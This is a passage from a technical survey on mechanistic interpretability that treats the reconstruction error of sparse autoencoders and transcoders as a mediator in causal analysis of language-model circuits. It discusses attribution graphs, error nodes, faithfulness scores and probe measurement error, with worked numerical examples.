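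The frozen attention patterns also hide causes that do not appear even as error nodes. In one example, Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens around the letter B, but did not show why the model chose 1945 over the other years. The model's knowledge of the date had determined where it attended, and the method takes attention as given. An exposure that acts through attention changes the weights on the edges, so a graph with no reconstruction error would still omit it.

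An attribution graph explains the output on one prompt, whereas a mediation analysis explains the change in output between two prompts. A feature that is equally active on both prompts can dominate the graph but contribute nothing to the change.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran into this problem in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* when they studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they analysed had active features for "accountant", which promoted "an". Only a small share of the graph's flow passed through such planning features, probably because much of the rest came from features that signal the need for an article and promote both forms equally. Yet setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". An analyst can reduce the problem by tracing the difference between the two articles'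 scores instead of the score of one, an option in Hanna and colleagues' software.

### Letting the error respond

Marks and colleagues include the error in the circuit alongside the features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They replace each activation with the sum of its reconstruction and its error. This sum equals the original activation, but it lets the analyst patch each feature strength $f_i$, and the error vector as a whole, as a separate node. When the analyst patches an error, everything downstream responds, including the errors of later layers.

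Marks and colleagues consider two gradient estimates of these effects. The cheaper one, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a node by the slope of the output at the original input:

$$\widehat{IE}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all nodes at once. By the chain rule, the slope for feature $i$ is $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$ and the slope for the error is $\nabla_x m$. The dictionary's constant $b$ cancels between the two inputs, which leaves

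$$\nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i (\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,\Delta f_i + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change from the original input to the contrasting one. Within one activation, then, the estimated effects of the features and the error add up exactly to the estimated effect of the whole. The true effects may not, since later layers are nonlinear.

A slope at a single point can also be misleading. If the output is $\max(0, z-1)$ and the exposure moves $z$ from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1, but the slope at $z = 0$ is zero and attribution patching finds no effect. The alternative is to average the slope over several points between the two values:

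$$\widehat{IE}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues used ten points. In this example, the slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is correct. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used the averaged version.

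To get a circuit, they average each node's effect over many examples and keep the nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold $T_N$. They do the same for edges with a second threshold, $T_E$. The effect of an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ is approximately

$$\nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

They subtract the part of the effect between two residual-stream nodes that passes through an attention or MLP node between them. An error can be at either end of an edge. In the small network, the edge from $f_1$ to $e_2$ has an effect of $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$, which is the part of $f_1$'s effect that the attribution graph cut off.

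When software computes the error as $x - \hat{x}$, a rise in a feature raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount. These changes cancel, so every feature appears to have no effect. Marks and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient through the error. They then pass the gradient of the whole activation straight back to earlier layers, which would otherwise receive the wrong gradients.

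In the small network, patching $f_1$ changes the output by 6 and patching $e_1$ changes it by 2. At the second component, the effects are 5 for $f_2$ and 3 for $e_2$. The table compares these effects with those from the other treatments.

| Treatment of the error | Total effect | Features | Error | Other paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 6 | 4 (67%) | none | 2 (33%) |
| Held constant | 10 | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
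| Full node, first component | 10 | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| Full node, second component | 10 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |

The features' share thus ranges from 40% to 67% for the same network, pair of dictionaries and exposure. With full error nodes, the share also depends on which component the analyst measures, and each share is correct for its own component. Adding effects across components would count the same units twice, since the four node effects sum to 16 while the network's total effect is 10.

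A threshold on effect size can favor the error term over the features. All the directions that a dictionary misses at one position form a single node, while the effect it captures may be spread over hundreds of features. If 100 features each have an effect of 0.05 and the error has an effect of 2, a threshold of 0.1 keeps the error and removes all the features, even though their effects sum to 5.

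A strict threshold also discards much of the behaviour. For verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so about four fifths of the model's performance on the task depended on what they had left out. Circuits found with lower thresholds accounted for far more of the performance, but much less once they removed the residual-stream error nodes.

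### Training a dictionary that leaves less over

Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better dictionaries. Improving the dictionary is therefore an alternative to finding the right way to treat its error, provided the improvement does not change how effects are attributed in some less visible way.

What counts as error is partly a matter of convention. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in image generators, represents a transcoder's constant output separately in the graph. Adding it to the error would be mathematically equivalent, but the error nodes would then no longer measure only what the transcoder failed to capture.

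Cross-layer transcoders make a larger change. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, on a prompt that asks which country has Copenhagen as its capital. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, a few features in the first layer replaced the whole chain. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

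Short paths are less fragile, because a dictionary that misses one link in a chain of seven cuts off everything before it. But if the original model passes the information along layer by layer, the intermediate layers are mediators, and the cross-layer graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues give an example. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. An analyst who asked how much of Copenhagen's effect passes through Denmark features in the middle layers could get quite different answers from the two dictionaries, and could not tell why from the error nodes.

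An adapter shrinks the problem by modelling less. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, wanted to know what changed inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, when further training turned it into a reasoning model. They kept each MLP of the original model and trained a transcoder $T$ to supply only the difference:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x).$$

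On average, 0.1 to 10 features were active per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical dictionary that reconstructs everything. Hu and colleagues did not correct for the remaining error, but the model with adapters stayed coherent over thousands of tokens. They compared its most likely next token with the reasoning model's.

| Model compared with the reasoning model | Different top token |
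|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with fully retrained MLPs and no adapter | 8.5% |

Even full retraining left a gap of 8.5%, so Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to their training data, which differed from the data used to train the reasoning model. Sparsity seems to have contributed little to the difference.

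The adapter suits an analysis in which the exposure is the extra training and the mediators are the changes that training made to the MLPs. It would help little in tracing the effect of changing "teacher" to "teachers", because most of that effect would pass through the original MLPs, whose computation is exact but which nobody has divided into features.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues summarise how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes with two scores. They first replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

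$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output, or a weighted average if the graph has several outputs.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths from input tokens to the output that run entirely through features. It defines the completeness score as a weighted average, across nodes, of the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or tokens instead of errors. More influential nodes get more weight.

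In the small network's graph, the input has an influence of $0.2$ through the path that skips both components and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ through the two features, so the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's incoming edges that do not come from errors. This share is 70% for the output, 80% for $f_2$ and 100% for $f_1$. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.79. Completeness is higher because it counts the inputs to $f_2$ that the graph explains, even though an error also feeds $f_2$.

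Real graphs have similar scores. For a prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and about 0.8 for replacement. For one prompt asking GPT-2 for the opposite of "large", the replacement score was 0.77.

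The dictionaries in *CLT-Forge* explain only about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so completeness can be 0.95 even when the reconstruction error is sizeable. Dictionaries can also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the dictionary with the best completeness and replacement scores over 300 conversations had a slightly worse reconstruction error than the next-best dictionary (0.167 against 0.162). Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

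Most readers see only a pruned version of the graph that these scores describe. Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph before they interpret it, and they count the removed nodes as errors when they score the pruned version. For one prompt asking for an acronym, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. A published circuit diagram therefore usually leaves out more of the computation than the dictionary's error alone does.

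The replacement score is more sensitive than the completeness score to a change that the dictionary cannot represent. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, then built attribution graphs for the edited model using a dictionary trained on the unedited one. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the dictionary could no longer model. In mediation terms, the edit is the exposure, and much of its effect went into the error. An analyst who checked only completeness could easily have missed this.

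Neither score is a share of an effect as mediation analysis defines it. The calculation uses absolute values, so it adds contributions that cancel in the model. If the features raise the output by 1 and the error lowers it by 1, the output counts as half explained, even though the features contribute as much as they would if the error had no effect.

High scores also do not imply that a graph's features have more control over the model. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used simple rules to sort features into groups such as "Texas" and "capital". For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their groups had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Groups that a person had already made for the same prompt, using far fewer features, scored 0.70 and 0.30.

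They then asked the same question about a city in each of the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by weakening the features for that state and strengthening those from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and 38 with the human ones, so the two sets of groups gave almost the same control despite a large gap in their scores. Choosing features by their influence in the graph instead worked for at most 6 states, even though those features had more influence in total.

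### The same outputs from a different mechanism

A transcoder can have perfect scores and still divide an effect wrongly. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case in which one can check this, because the true mechanism is known. The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two simple units for each number:

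$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Each output depends only on its own input.

Olah trained a transcoder to reproduce this model with few active features. On randomly generated inputs, it learned almost exactly the true units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point $p$, whose first three entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

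$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

which responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The original model does nothing special with that point. But the true units need three active features to reproduce it, and the new feature does so alone, so a training penalty on active features favours it.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $p$ the feature has strength $3 - 2 = 1$ and gives exactly the right output, so completeness and replacement would both be 1 in an attribution graph. Yet the feature receives equal edges from the first three inputs, so the graph attributes a third of the first output to each of them. In the true model, the first output depends only on the first input, so two thirds of it is misattributed. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9 and no other feature becomes active, the transcoder lowers all three outputs by 0.1, whereas the true model lowers only the first.

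A transcoder replaces a step of the model's computation and may learn a different method that gives the same results on the training data. As Olah points out, an SAE cannot fail in quite this way, because it describes what an activation contains and the original model still does the computing. Researchers who switch from SAEs to transcoders to get cleaner edges therefore take on a new risk. Each transcoder still has to reproduce the output of a single layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the original.

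The toy example also suggests a test. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of slopes that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. At $p$, the true model's Jacobian links each of the first three outputs only to its own input, while the transcoder's links each of them to all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

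the false feature disappeared, although some of the genuine ones came out slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder for a real language model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons that each represent several concepts add small slopes of no interest.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies a test of this kind to six published transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models and compares them with a baseline that keeps only some of the model's own neurons active. In late layers, the cosine similarity between the transcoders' Jacobians and the true ones was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the baseline's. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' similarity. The other features contributed only about 0.1 in most layers.

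Another way to compare mechanisms is to disturb both models and see whether they react alike. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing the first. That is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, though some of the agreement follows from the method. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match, so the informative comparison is between effects further along the chain.

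Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer. Larger dictionaries had better completeness and replacement scores, but the local replacement models built with them matched the original's responses slightly less well in direction and considerably less well in magnitude.

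## Finding out what the error term carries

Error nodes often account for a sizeable part of a circuit, and how to treat them depends on what they contain. If the error contains variables that the model uses, deleting it removes a real mediator. But the error might instead be an artefact of the dictionary, in which case deleting it could do damage only because the reconstruction alone differs from any activation that later layers received in training.

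If deleting the error does harm, that does not show that the error mediates the exposure's effect. An error that adds the same amount to both outputs carries none of that effect, just like a feature that is equally active on both prompts. A test for mediation has to measure how the error changes with the exposure and how that change affects the output.

### Comparing the error with random noise

A simple way to test whether the error is harmless noise is to compare it with random noise of the same size. In 2024, a researcher did this with SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using about 2 million tokens of text. At each token, the researcher replaced the activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, then measured the KL divergence between the model's new and original predictions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is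 from another. It also detects changes that leave the correct word's probability the same, which a measure based on the loss would not detect.

The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so this corresponds to a disturbance about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

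Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors that build up from one token to the next did not explain it either, because the gap remained when the researcher replaced the activation at a single token. The gap varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions did no more damage than random noise of the same size, while others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too.

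However, random noise is a weak baseline. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and a random direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any given direction. Most of the noise therefore lies outside the directions that matter to later layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in follow-up work the gap disappears when the baseline instead moves the activation along the difference between two real activations.

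Reconstruction errors thus seem to do about as much damage as other displacements along directions in which activations normally vary. We would expect this if the error contained features the dictionary had missed, but distortion of the features it had learned could produce the same result. The comparison therefore rules out featureless noise but does not identify what the error contains.

### The part that a linear map predicts

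Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error itself. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation,

$$\epsilon(x) \approx Bx + c,$$

and called the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

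The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage could account for only part of this predictability. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5.

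Missing features are a natural explanation for the linear error. If a dictionary lacks one feature, and that feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, the error is exactly that feature and a linear map can recover it perfectly. Larger dictionaries have room for more features, and Engels and colleagues found that these dictionaries had less linear error. But at the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary size when the number of active features stayed about the same. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will never eliminate the error.

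Engels and colleagues suspected that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. They tested this by training a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The differences are modest, so the two parts probably contain the same kinds of content in different proportions.

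The nonlinear part can also consist entirely of a real feature. Suppose a feature's true strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the dictionary records it correctly above 0.5 but as zero below that. The error then equals the feature's strength below 0.5 and is zero above it. A linear map explains only 20% of the variance in this error. If an exposure raised the feature from 0.2 to 0.4, its whole effect would pass through an error that is mostly nonlinear.

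A better encoder might not help with such weak features, because a limit on the number of active features forces it to leave some out. For several dictionaries, Engels and colleagues kept the directions and the usual number of active features but used a slower search to choose which features to activate. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

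One experiment tested whether both parts of the error matter to the model by running Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions from layer 20 and adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. Analysts therefore cannot assume that later layers ignore the nonlinear error. However, the experiment does not show what the error contributes, because adding back either part also brings the activation closer to its normal value.

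Some of the error can be traced to upstream features. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the layer-20 error from SAE reconstructions of that layer's inputs, which are the previous residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs. Each reconstruction predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error. Such predictions could connect part of a circuit's error node to known features, but at least in this case most of the node would remain unexplained.

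### Dictionaries that leave a different error

The text used to train the dictionary also affects what ends up in the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with similar numbers of active features. In the 9B model, the error was smaller and a linear map predicted less of it.

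O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical dictionaries learned features that a general dictionary leaves in its linear error. If so, an exposure such as changing "fever" to "rash" in a prompt could act mainly through the error in one dictionary and mainly through features in the other, even though the model is the same. They did not build circuits to check this. The medical dictionaries may have done better partly because the text was familiar, since they were trained on 49 million of the collection's roughly 50 million tokens.

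Another approach is to change which activations the dictionary reconstructs. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they chose the layer whose activation contributed most to predicting the next token, according to a gradient-based estimate. They then asked whether the SAE's error pointed in a direction that mattered for the prediction.

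The error mostly did not align with the gradient of the prediction. The average absolute cosine similarity between the two was 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected for random directions. It was 0.0329 for the original activations and 0.0420 for their reconstructions. Judging from these numbers alone, the error seems nearly irrelevant to the output.

Zeng and colleagues got a different result with an intervention. They split the error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then added each part back to the reconstruction. The table shows the model's loss, where lower is better.

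| Activation used | Loss | Change from reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 | |
| With the parallel part of the error | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| With the perpendicular part of the error | 4.108 | +0.330 |

A linear approximation would predict no effect from the perpendicular part, but its effect was three times as large as the parallel part's. The gradient describes only very small changes, and the error is large enough for the model's curvature to matter. Attribution patching uses the same kind of approximation, so it could estimate an effect near zero for such an error node even when replacing the whole error would change the output considerably.

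Leaving out the error improved the model's predictions. The loss was about 0.20 lower with reconstructions than with the original activations, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to removing the perpendicular part. The improvement remained when they chose the layer using the model's own most likely token, so it did not depend on knowing the correct next token.

However, a dictionary can improve predictions without being a better account of the original model. ScopeSAE's reconstructions changed the output probabilities much more than an ordinary TopK SAE's did, with a KL divergence of 495 versus 109 on the same scale. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the part of the SAE that builds the reconstruction to stay closer to the original predictions, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared. An analysis of how the original model works has to include anything the model uses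 that makes its predictions worse.

### Removing errors from circuits

Circuit experiments measure the error's role in a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested verb-agreement circuits with every error node removed, and again with only the attention and MLP error nodes removed. Removing the residual-stream errors as well did far more damage and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach.

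The location of the residual-stream errors may explain part of this difference. Deleting a residual-stream error affects everything that passes through that layer, whereas deleting an MLP's error affects only what that MLP adds. Deleting a residual-stream error could therefore do more damage even if the error contained no more unexplained computation per unit of length.

Features were also essential to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit, even with every error left in place. The errors evidently did not provide a complete backup for the features. Features and errors may both be necessary, in which case the losses from removing each separately can add up to more than the model's total performance.

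A small research team examined the residual-stream errors in Gemma-2-2B more closely, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their results are preliminary. The model had to choose a verb after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The team first replicated the finding that removing residual-stream errors does more damage than removing attention and MLP errors.

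They then noticed a problem with their faithfulness scores, which they calculated for each prompt and then averaged. The score's denominator is the difference between the full model and the fully ablated one, which can be tiny when the model has little preference between the two verbs. For example, if the full model scores 0.3, the ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.8, the circuit's faithfulness is $(0.8-0.2)/(0.3-0.2) = 6$.

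The team therefore kept only the 16,433 of the original 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. For a circuit with about 1,000 nodes, mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The new mean still combined very different results, as the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

This drop does not directly undermine Marks and colleagues' published scores. They averaged performance over prompts before calculating the ratio, so a few tiny denominators matter much less. But either kind of average can hide prompts on which a circuit explains almost nothing.

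### Restoring features after removing the errors

The team mainly wanted to know why errors matter so much at the last word before the verb. In the circuit, attention moves information about the subject to that word at around layer 16, and a feature for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Several influential error nodes come before this feature. The team suspected that the model builds the feature over several layers, and that the errors contain unfinished steps that no single layer's dictionary represents as a feature.

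If so, restoring the finished feature should repair the damage from removing the errors. To test this, the team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the final two, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. The team then restored selected features to their values in the intact model.

Restoring about 25 important features around layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone did little. Much of the damage seemed to pass through a limited set of features at a particular depth. The simplest form of the hypothesis, that a single plural-subject feature explains the whole effect, was therefore wrong.

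In mediation terms, the errors would be early mediators whose effect passes through later features, as the effect of $e_1$ passes through $f_2$ in the small network with two dictionaries. As in that network, the share of the effect credited to the errors would depend on where the analyst measured it.

Restoration is weaker evidence about the errors themselves. The restored features may carry enough information about the subject to determine the verb, whatever caused the earlier damage. A useful control would damage the same layers with random noise until faithfulness also fell to 0.13, then restore the same features. If faithfulness recovered just as well, the restoration result would show that those features are important, but not that the errors normally help to compute them.

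Other ablations suggested that the errors in layers 11 to 18 matter most. Removing all of them lowered faithfulness to about 0.3, whereas removing a few neighbouring errors in early layers usually did little harm. The early errors may still matter, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate when one is missing.

### Unfinished computation or unfamiliar activations

Another researcher proposed a less interesting explanation for the restoration result. The errors may contain nothing specific to the task, and removing them may give later layers activations so unfamiliar that those layers no longer compute the right features. Restoring the features would repair the damage in this case too. The researcher suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors that Engels and colleagues had distinguished. If only the nonlinear part mattered, unfamiliar activations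 would be the more likely explanation.

The split would help but could not settle the question, because a real feature can appear in the nonlinear error when a dictionary omits its weaker values. The team got better evidence by patching the errors alone. When they replaced an error with its value from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse, the model shifted toward the other verb form. If the errors only kept activations normal, swapping one normal error for another should have had no consistent effect on the choice of verb. The researcher agreed that this made unfamiliar activations a much weaker explanation, though they could still play a part alongside number information in the errors.

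The errors may also contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed. The team found this hard to believe because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have had to miss the same thing in a common grammatical task. But these failures would be correlated, because information in the residual stream usually persists from one layer to the next, and dictionaries trained in the same way may well miss it each time. In GPT-2 Small, tokens that were hard to reconstruct at one layer also tended to be hard to reconstruct at others.

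An experimenter could measure how much of the damage comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar activations by replacing the errors in layers 11 to 18 with errors from other sentences that follow the same template. Some of these sentences would have a subject of the same grammatical number as the original, and others a subject of the opposite number.

| Errors in layers 11 to 18 | Result if errors carry the subject's number | Result if errors only keep activations normal |
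|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct verb | Correct verb |
| Removed | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| From a sentence with the same number | Performance mostly recovers | Performance mostly recovers |
| From a sentence with the opposite number | Performance falls, or the verb changes | Performance mostly recovers |

An error from another sentence will not match the reconstruction exactly, but the mismatch should be similar in the last two rows. The difference between those rows would therefore estimate the effect of the subject's number that passes through the errors. The gain from using errors with the opposite number instead of removing the errors would roughly estimate how much of the damage from removal came from unfamiliar activations. Repeating the comparison with only the linear or nonlinear part of the error would show which part carries the information.

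The same design would not distinguish unfinished computation from an ordinary feature that every dictionary missed, since both encode the subject's grammatical number. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need a dictionary trained on several layers at once, which might detect a feature while the model is still computing it. The team tried to train one, but many of its features never became active.

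They also trained probes to see whether the errors contained other information, such as whether a sentence about a city was true. At first, the probes seemed to work slightly better on the errors than on the complete activations, which would be surprising for something the dictionary had discarded. The advantage disappeared when the team used logistic regression instead of their original method. Such comparisons can therefore depend on how well the probe is trained as well as on what the error contains.

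### Looking for signs of failed reasoning

If errors contain computation that a dictionary does not capture, a large error share might be a sign that the model is about to make a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of its written reasoning. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected.

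The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of the best of ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or activations. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
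| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about mistakes, but this is not evidence that error nodes predict them. Zhao and colleagues describe graphs of input tokens, transcoder features and output tokens, and they highlight properties of the features and their connections. The signs of failure also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on the school maths problems, worse than the best method that did not use graphs.

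If unusual reasoning steps are harder for transcoders to reconstruct, the features in the graphs of those steps may look abnormal because of poor reconstruction, whether or not the original model makes a mistake. Researchers could check this by recording the reconstruction error for each step. They could then test whether the error's size or influence predicts mistakes after accounting for the features, and whether the features still predict mistakes on steps that the transcoders reconstruct well.

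In at least one case, a mistake did depend on a feature. When asked to evaluate $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, the model added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

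## Using probes and single features to stand for a concept

Some analysts want to know how much of an effect passes through one named concept, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the first letter of a word. They measure the concept with a probe or a single SAE feature, much as an epidemiologist measures smoking with a questionnaire. The concept has a true value, since a word either starts with S or does not, but the measurement is sometimes wrong. A probe is also outside the network, so its errors do not change the output, just as misreporting how much someone smokes does not change their lungs.

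Epidemiologists use sensitivity and specificity to measure error in yes-or-no mediators, and the same measures apply to probes. For a probe that detects plural subjects, sensitivity is the share of plural subjects it labels plural, and specificity is the share of singular subjects it labels singular.

Researchers usually estimate these rates from labels for the text, but the mediator is what the model represents. If the model misidentifies the subject of a long sentence, a probe that accurately reads the model's representation will count as wrong. A probe can also agree with the labels more closely than the model's representation does. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) points out that a probe's score reflects both what the model represents and the probe's own ability to learn the task.

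### A regression with a good probe

Suppose a set of prompts contains the noun "sheep", which can be singular or plural. The exposure is an extra sentence about a flock, which raises the share of prompts on which the model treats "sheep" as plural from 30% to 70%. The outcome is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Treating the noun as plural adds 4 units to the outcome, and the extra sentence adds 1 unit in other ways. The indirect effect is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, the direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 2.6.

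The analyst measures the mediator with a probe that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its errors do not otherwise depend on the exposure or the outcome. With the extra sentence, it labels

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 64.5\%$$

of the prompts plural. Without the sentence, the figure is 30.5%. The measured effect of the exposure on the mediator is therefore 0.34 instead of 0.40.

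The slope on the mediator shrinks too. Within each exposure group, the covariance between the true and recorded values is $0.85 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.1785$, where 0.85 is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. If the groups are equal in size, the within-group variance of the recorded value averages 0.2205. A regression without an interaction term then gives a slope of $4 \times 0.1785/0.2205 = 3.24$, so the estimated indirect effect is $0.34 \times 3.24 = 1.10$.

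| | True value | Estimate with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| Direct effect | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Total effect | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Mediated share | 62% | 42% |

Although the probe is right on more than 90% of prompts, using it to stand for the concept inflates the estimated direct effect by half. The next table shows where the extra half unit comes from.

| Share of prompts that are truly plural | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
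|---|---|---|
| Among those the probe labels plural | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| Among those the probe labels singular | 4.3% | 19.7% |

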